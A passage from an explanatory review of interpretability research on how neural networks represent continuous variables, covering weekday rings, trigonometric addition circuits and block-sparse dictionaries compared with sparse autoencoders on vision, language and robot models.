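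Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. But the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly for neighboring days, and the values between neighboring days are the ones in question. The ring is also much smaller at later tokens than at the weekday itself, although only a later token can represent both days in the sentence.

Wurgaft and colleagues made the sums harder for Llama 3.1 70B by adding up to 20 days. The model became less certain, and its activations formed a series of rings, one for each range of additions. Here too, uncertainty varied along a separate dimension.

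Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything else that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring. In the remaining excerpts, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Neighboring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so this spread appeared to fill the gaps.

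To test this, the researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes equally in all seven days. The spread fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven separate clusters, so the preceding text had shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

Seven clusters alone would be unsurprising, since each excerpt ends in one of seven words. It is more informative that no common kind of context shifted points around the ring. If people often wrote about times between days, and the model represented those times on the ring, some excerpts should have shown such a shift.

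Together, the tests make it unlikely that Llama uses the weekday ring as a continuous scale. For weekdays, the sparse-coding model assumes seven directions, each with a strength that can vary. An SAE with one latent for each weekday might therefore accurately describe seven states rather than break up a continuous variable.

It is unknown how far this extends to other variables. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. They also note that they did not test a continuously varying concept such as color.

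### Circles in arithmetic

A network can also use a curve in a calculation without using every point on it. Numbers are the best-studied case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent an integer a as

C·(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where the matrix C places these nine numbers in the activation. The first number puts the integers on a line, and each value of T adds a circle that repeats every T integers. With one circle, the shape is a helix. The circle for T = 10 represents the last digit, and the one for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

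Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, in the most detail. They gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activation for that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 in the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the actual activation, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

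The researchers also tested for continuity. They fitted a circle with T = 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, then projected the missing numbers onto its plane. These landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. The circle therefore predicts the positions of numbers left out of the fit, which the weekday studies didn't show. But the test used only integers and didn't include values between them, such as 92.5.

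According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by combining angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. The researchers tried adding along a straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The line had an R² of 0.997, but it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums under 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. GPT-J's mistakes also fit the idea that it combines angles, since most of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly ten, which leaves the last digit correct.

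They could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models. The helix did worse than principal components on three of the five other tasks they tried, including integer division, so the models' representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

#### Months as base-10 numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then turning 14 into February. It handles weekdays and the hours of the day in the same way. A model that adds numbers by combining angles might instead move halfway around the circle of months.

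They first searched for the part of the activation that carries the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. The inputs came together at the last token in layer 18, but there was no clear circle for the answer there. Probes could find one reliably only from layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had begun to represent the answer. The circle for the starting month was present at that month's own token throughout.

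To test whether layer 18 holds an ordinary sum, Feucht and colleagues moved part of the activation from one prompt to another. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they were about as accurate as the model normally is. When they moved it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted number, counting answers that were 100 too large as correct.

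Three and fifteen both correspond to March, so they would have the same position on a circle of twelve months. The activations at layer 18 must have differed for the two numbers, because they led the model to output different numbers. Even when the model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", it had often computed the correct sum, 30.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24% without these neurons, and was 86% when they were the only ones left in that MLP. The neurons form groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 integers. One neuron, for example, combines a signal for starting hours divisible by five with a signal for added amounts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Each neuron writes in a fixed direction in the plane of its group's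 circle, and the contributions add up to a vector that points to the answer.

The model therefore calculates with circles, but they represent base-10 numbers, not the calendar. This weakens the case that the model computes with the calendar ring. Engels and colleagues had taken a ring at layer 25 of Mistral as a hint that the model adds angles. In Llama, a ring at that depth appears only after the addition is done. It may just be how the model prepares its answer, which would also explain why Wurgaft and colleagues could steer so smoothly at layer 28. This is compatible with the earlier finding that moving the starting day around its ring changes the answer, because the model needs the day's number and may get it from that ring.

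The base-10 circles may not be continuous either. A circle that repeats every five integers needs only five positions, and neither arithmetic study tested whether a model can use the points between them. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so another model might still work directly on the calendar ring.

### What a test of color or temperature would need

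*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) includes a small experiment on color with vision-language models. In one series of 11 images, the color changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, and the models' representations were consistent with continuous change. Training a model to connect images with words could instead have pulled every shade toward the nearest color name.

A full test would also examine what later layers do with the shades in between. One could fit a curve to half of Bhalla and colleagues' hex codes and check whether the other half land where the curve predicts, after removing shifts that the rest of the sentence causes. Steering should then start as early as possible, perhaps at the first layer where a probe can read the color, with measurements at several later layers. Layer 2 may be too early because each hex code can span several tokens that the model has to combine.

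The output also needs a finer scale than seven words. For temperature, the model could convert the value to Celsius. For color, it could judge which of two similar shades is closer. In both cases, researchers should compare the model's answer when steered to a point with its answer for a real input at that point. They should also steer the model by the same distance off the curve, as Gupta and colleagues did with the time of day.

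If the response to equal steps is uneven, jumps at the borders between color names, or between "chilly" and "nice", would suggest that the model sorts the scale into categories. Latents that match those categories would then describe it well. If the response is even and a steered teal has the same effects as a real teal, the borders between latents come from the dictionary.

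## Whether dictionaries of multi-dimensional blocks do better

An SAE latent has only one direction. If that is why SAEs split up continuous variables, a dictionary whose units are blocks of several directions should represent each variable with a single block. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues tested such dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The design follows from their prior, which separates a variable's presence from its value and therefore penalizes the number of active blocks but not the position within a block.

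### How a block works

A block-sparse dictionary has G blocks of b directions each. It rebuilds an activation as

x̂ = Σ zgDg,

where Dg contains the directions of block g, and zg is a list of b coordinates. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix to get the coordinates of every block. It then computes each block's length ‖zg‖, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, keeps the k longest blocks, and sets all the others to zero. Within the blocks it keeps, no coordinate changes, so a block is always on or off as a whole.

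The coordinates can be negative, unlike the activity of an SAE latent. Suppose one block has the two directions u and v of the circle of months. The block can represent the whole year, with June at (−1, 0) and September at (0, −1). If neither coordinate could be negative, it could represent only the quarter of the circle from December to March.

The length of zg shows how strongly the variable is present, and its direction shows the value. For example, January at double strength has the coordinates (1.73, 1), so the length is 2 and the angle is 30 degrees. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so Fel and colleagues compute the principal components of everything the block contributes and use those as axes. For images, they turn the first three components into a color for each patch. In one vision model block from their blog post, the color changes smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the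 top.

They tried three designs. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. In the Grassmannian version, the directions within a block are perpendicular, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, apart from one scaling factor. The Group Lasso version subtracts a learned threshold from each block's length and switches off blocks shorter than the threshold, so it has no fixed k. Its training also penalizes the sum of the lengths.

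Fel and colleagues compare the blocks with the b = 1 case of the vanilla version, which is a TopK SAE with signed latents. Two signed latents can span a circle, whereas an ordinary SAE needs three latents. Because the baseline also has signed latents, any advantage of the blocks over it must come from the grouping.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first used artificial activations, as Bhalla and colleagues had. They placed 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and summed points from four of these shapes at a time. The shapes' embedding dimensions sum to about 237, almost twice the 128 available, so the subspaces must overlap.

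For each manifold, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the manifold was present, then measured the fraction of the variance in the manifold's contribution that this block alone could reconstruct. The fraction could reach 0.99 if the true subspaces were known.

| Dictionary | Variance recovered per manifold | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three block-sparse designs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
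| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The test counts at most as many latents per manifold as the manifold has embedding dimensions. This is a fair way to test whether the SAE captures a manifold compactly, but it does not measure whether the SAE has lost the manifold. An SAE that tiled a circle perfectly with twelve latents would also score badly, because only two of them would count.

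SMixAE and MFA are rival designs that also use multi-dimensional units and were made for language models. Francel's SMixAE compresses the activation to a few coordinates in each of many small "experts", shrinks negative values, and selects experts across a whole batch. Fel and colleagues removed the shrinking and selected the longest units separately for each activation, which raised the score to 0.85.

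Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) assumes that each activation comes from one of many regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace. When several regions could have produced an activation, MFA averages them with weights that add up to one. For a sentence about a Tuesday in March, an equal average would give half of Tuesday plus half of March, but the activation contains both in full. Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces that MFA had learned but allowed several to be added together, which raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88. They describe this as a workable trick without a coherent probabilistic model.

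The ranking in the table partly reflects the choice of artificial data, which are sums of points from a few low-dimensional subspaces, exactly as the block-sparse designs assume. Like the early toy tests of SAEs, the result shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

#### Manifolds that still split

Even then, it doesn't always work. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on very similar data, using 256 blocks of three directions with four active. The average recovery was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Fel and colleagues' scores may differ partly because they reported each design at its best settings.

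Some manifolds had split across two blocks. The two blocks covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same subspace, as if one had the u coordinate of the months and the other the v coordinate, whereas SAE latents cover different ranges of values. Which manifolds split varied with the random start of training, and each manifold fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs, so their shapes did not make splitting unavoidable.

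Changing the number of blocks didn't help. Allowing more of them to be active made things worse, and with eight active blocks for four manifolds, every manifold split. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave SAEs too many active latents. Choosing k, the number active at once, for a real network is still a problem with blocks.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Two blocks that share a manifold can then no longer be selected together, so each learns to reconstruct more of it, until one is always selected over the other. The rule raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90% on artificial data in which some manifolds tended to occur together.

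### Whether blocks give a shorter description

For real activations there is no known answer to compare with, and reconstruction error can't decide the matter either, because it falls whenever a dictionary gets more blocks, larger blocks or more active ones. Fel and colleagues instead asked how many bits it takes to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. They add up four costs:

bits = log₂(ways to choose k blocks from G) + coordinates + remaining error + dictionary.

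The size of the dictionary is divided among all the activations it describes. To choose the accuracy, the researchers rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, more and more coarsely. Image classification hardly got worse until the R² between the rounded and original activations fell below 0.8, while depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9.

Fel and colleagues then trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions. At an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest description with two to four directions per block. The vanilla version did best with one to three, so its best block was sometimes a single direction, which is an ordinary latent. Group Lasso tolerated larger blocks but left more error to transmit. They caution that the minima in description length are shallow, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular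 block size.

#### Where the saving comes from

Blocks do not obviously save any bits. If 1,024 circular variables are each tiled by 32 latents, there are 32,768 latents, so naming one active latent takes 15 bits. This identifies both the variable and its value to the nearest tile. With blocks, naming the variable takes 10 bits and giving its angle to one of 32 levels takes 5, which is also 15 in total.

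The code lengths differ once several latents are active for one variable. Naming two of the 32,768 latents separately takes 29 bits. If the two are always neighbors on the same circle, naming the gap between them is enough and takes 15 bits. Naming them separately wastes the other 14 bits because it does not use the information about which latents are neighbors. Dilution wastes far more because a dozen or more latents are active per variable.

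Fel and colleagues' main explanation of the saving depends on this waste. By their formula, choosing 16 blocks of three directions from 16,384 such blocks takes 180 bits, while choosing 48 separate latents from 49,152 takes 545. But if those latents always became active in the same groups of three, a record of the groups would make it possible to specify the active latents in 180 bits too. This part of the saving is a reason to group directions, but it doesn't show that the grouping has to happen during training, or that the network treats the variable as one unit.

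In the published curves, the description gets shorter for a different reason. Each curve keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed while the block size grows, so identifying the active blocks always takes the same number of bits. The description gets shorter because transmitting a second or third coordinate takes fewer bits than it removes from the error. This is better evidence about the activations themselves, because it means that when one direction is active, a few particular others tend to vary with it. However, the curves compare dictionaries of different sizes, since blocks of three have three times as many directions as the SAE on the same curve.

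#### How many dimensions a block uses

When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 directions per block, the blocks' average stable rank was only about three. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it counts weaker directions only in part. The paper also reports the effective rank, which counts them more fully. By that measure, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of their 16 directions. Calling the blocks three-dimensional therefore fairly describes where most of their variation lies, but it leaves out the weaker directions.

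A block also doesn't necessarily represent one variable. On their artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that contained up to three unrelated line segments. A three-dimensional block may hold either a surface or three features that could each have had its own latent.

Fel and colleagues tested a continuous variable they could control, lighting, by rendering twelve 3D models while moving the sun. They searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that tracked the lighting on every model. The length of one block closely tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another block tracked the shadow. They say that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, but they show no SAE results for these images. A single SAE latent can also represent brightness expressed as length, though it can't represent other kinds of continuous quantity.

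### One block for every curve

InceptionV1 is a better test because each of its curve-detector neurons, and each SAE latent trained on them, covers a limited range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary with 16 directions per block and found one block that was active for curves of every orientation.

As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into harmonics, waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles per rotation. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value after the curve rotates by 180 degrees, which might explain why some of the network's neurons respond to a curve in both orientations.

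Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the higher ones could be noise. To check, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried only 0.04% each. This rules out noise and shows that the block did not create the higher harmonics.

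They conclude that the many separate detectors are an artifact of how people read the network, and that the neurons read from one continuous manifold. But neurons that tile the orientations would produce the same harmonics. In a population of evenly spaced neurons, each with the clipped-cosine response from Sengupta and colleagues' theorem and active up to 45 degrees either side of its preferred orientation, the first four harmonics carry 46%, 32%, 16% and 5% of the variance. The corresponding figures for InceptionV1's raw response are 44%, 26%, 17% and 7%. The block describes the whole population compactly, but the harmonics are no evidence that the manifold is more basic than the neurons.

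The three harmonics in this block occupy six directions, but the block's stable rank is only about 3.4 if the first harmonic's 59% is divided equally between its two directions.

### Grouping latents after training

If most of the benefit lies in knowing which directions belong together, it may be cheaper to train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterward. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record only whether each latent is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and fit

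p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how much latent i being on raises or lowers the chance that latent j is on, once the model has accounted for all the other latents. Within one manifold, the couplings are positive under compact capture, strongly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution, so Bhalla and colleagues group latents with strong couplings of either sign.

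On artificial manifolds, the groups the method found matched the true groups and reproduced the manifolds' shapes. In an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the method found groups for temperature, color and political bias without anyone specifying these concepts in advance. It also found a group that nobody had described before, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colors, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three variables well, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is on given that another is. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate them well, although Engels and colleagues had found their weekday ring by clustering on that similarity. Nine latents are too few to settle which method is best.

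They call grouping a workaround because some latents respond to mixtures of things, which blurs the pattern of which latents are active together, and because the groups can only be as good as the tiling. Jerpelea and Ananthram's results support this caution. On artificial data, two other ways of grouping an SAE's latents raised recovery from 0.36 to 0.60 and 0.65. When some manifolds tended to occur together, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, while the block-sparse dictionary stayed at 0.77. They had also tried Ising-style couplings on SAEs from real vision models, without great success.

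So grouping recovers much of what blocks provide, at least when variables occur independently. But variables in text often occur together, as months and temperatures do, and a method based on joint activity may merge them.

### Language models and robots

Most of the favorable results so far come from vision models and from researchers at Goodfire or their collaborators. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would not suit language directly, and they write in their blog post that it is unlikely to be the right assumption everywhere.

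Dalili and Mahdavi of Pennsylvania State University tried a similar design on language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Their dictionary, SASA, selects each group of directions as a unit. It also penalizes the nuclear norm, which grows with the number of directions a group uses, so a group can end up with fewer dimensions than it was given.

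One experiment compared how an SAE and SASA represent the months in Mistral 7B. Of 77 SAE latents selected because they respond to the names of months, the twelve most important accounted for 28% of the set's activity. Of eight groups selected in SASA, the top two accounted for 67%. Within the main group, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

This is good evidence that blocks can reduce fragmentation in a language model, but it does not show that the model uses the months as a continuous scale. Weekdays also form a ring, yet Llama seems to treat them as seven separate states. A block would capture the same ring whether the model used a continuous scale or separate states.

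The comparison on GPT-2 was more careful and used matched budgets. SASA reduced absorption, a fault in which the latent for a general property stays off when a more specific latent covers the case. From a few coordinates, it also predicted more accurately which member of a family of related concepts was present, but it reconstructed the activations less well.

Dalili and Mahdavi also proved how quickly fragmentation must grow when too few latents can be active. Suppose that a variable's values cover part of a sphere in d dimensions, at distance t from zero, and that at most k latents can be active for it, with k less than d. To keep the error below ε, the number of latents must grow at least as fast as

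(t/ε)^((d − k)/k).

For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes twice as many latents. The bound no longer applies once k reaches d, so the proof, like the earlier calculation for the circle, supports blocks only when the limit on active latents is tight.

#### Steering a robot

In the most demanding practical test, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies vanilla blocks of three directions to models that turn camera images, an instruction and the robot's state into movements. The comparison SAE has the same design but one direction per unit, and was trained on the same 52 million activations.

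The researchers told a robot to pick up one of two objects, then changed a few units so that it would reach for the other. They tested this at three places in the model. The table shows how many units they had to change on average, and how much of the effect of replacing the whole activation these changes reproduced in new scenes.

| Part of the model changed | Blocks | Effect | SAE latents | Effect |
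|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 2.15 | 84% | 3.50 | 82% |
| Image patches | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Token that determines the movement | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks need fewer edits than the SAE for the name and the image, but each block contains three numbers. The image edit changes 61 numbers with blocks and 36 with the SAE, and the SAE's edit works better in new scenes. The results for the movement token are practically equal.

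Blocks did clearly better than SAE latents in full trials on a physical robot. Across 60 attempts, changing the blocks for the object's name led the robot to put the substitute object in the basket 93% of the time, compared with 75% for SAE latents. An object's identity is not a continuous variable, however, so this is mainly evidence that blocks are useful for steering. Other blocks in these models tracked continuous variables, including how far the gripper was open and the position of the robot's hand. Single SAE latents divided the hand's position into regions.

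Blocks of 16 directions had an average stable rank of about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3, so the right block size may depend on the network.

### Room for a variable is not enough

In all of Fel and colleagues' designs, the researcher chooses a single size for all the blocks. Variables differ in embedding dimension, so some blocks will be too large and others too small. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions. The larger blocks tended to be longer, so they were selected most often, even for line segments. When the researchers corrected for size, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often instead. A dictionary with every manifold in a block of the right size would have had a lower loss, but training did not find it, because moving a manifold to another block first increases the loss. SASA addresses the size problem by penalizing unused directions,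 but the penalty can only shrink a group that is already large enough.

Splitting also occurs in real networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks of three directions on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images and text. Most of the features they tested were split across several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026) tried to correct this with labels in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*. They used photographs in which people had outlined objects from 75 categories, and set the starting directions of one block from each category's patches. Further training rewarded a chosen block for being active on the object and for reconstructing how the object's activations differ from those of its surroundings.

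On DINOv3, with 4,096 blocks of twelve directions each, a single block trained without guidance captured 21% of this difference on average. With guidance it captured 43%, while the variance explained by the whole dictionary fell from 80% to 77%. Nearly all the gain came from the added rewards, and very little from the starting directions. The blocks were the same size with and without guidance, so the extra directions alone had not been enough to gather the information into one block.

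An object category is much more loosely defined than a year or an angle. The fur, ears, pose and lighting that make up a cat may well belong in separate blocks, and if so, a low score for a single block isn't a failure. The guidance also relies on labels, which researchers don't have for variables they haven't discovered yet. Some of its benefit carried over to categories that Chang and Krutsylo left out of the guidance. For these, the best single block detected the object in 66% of the images that contained it, compared with 57% without guidance, both at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.
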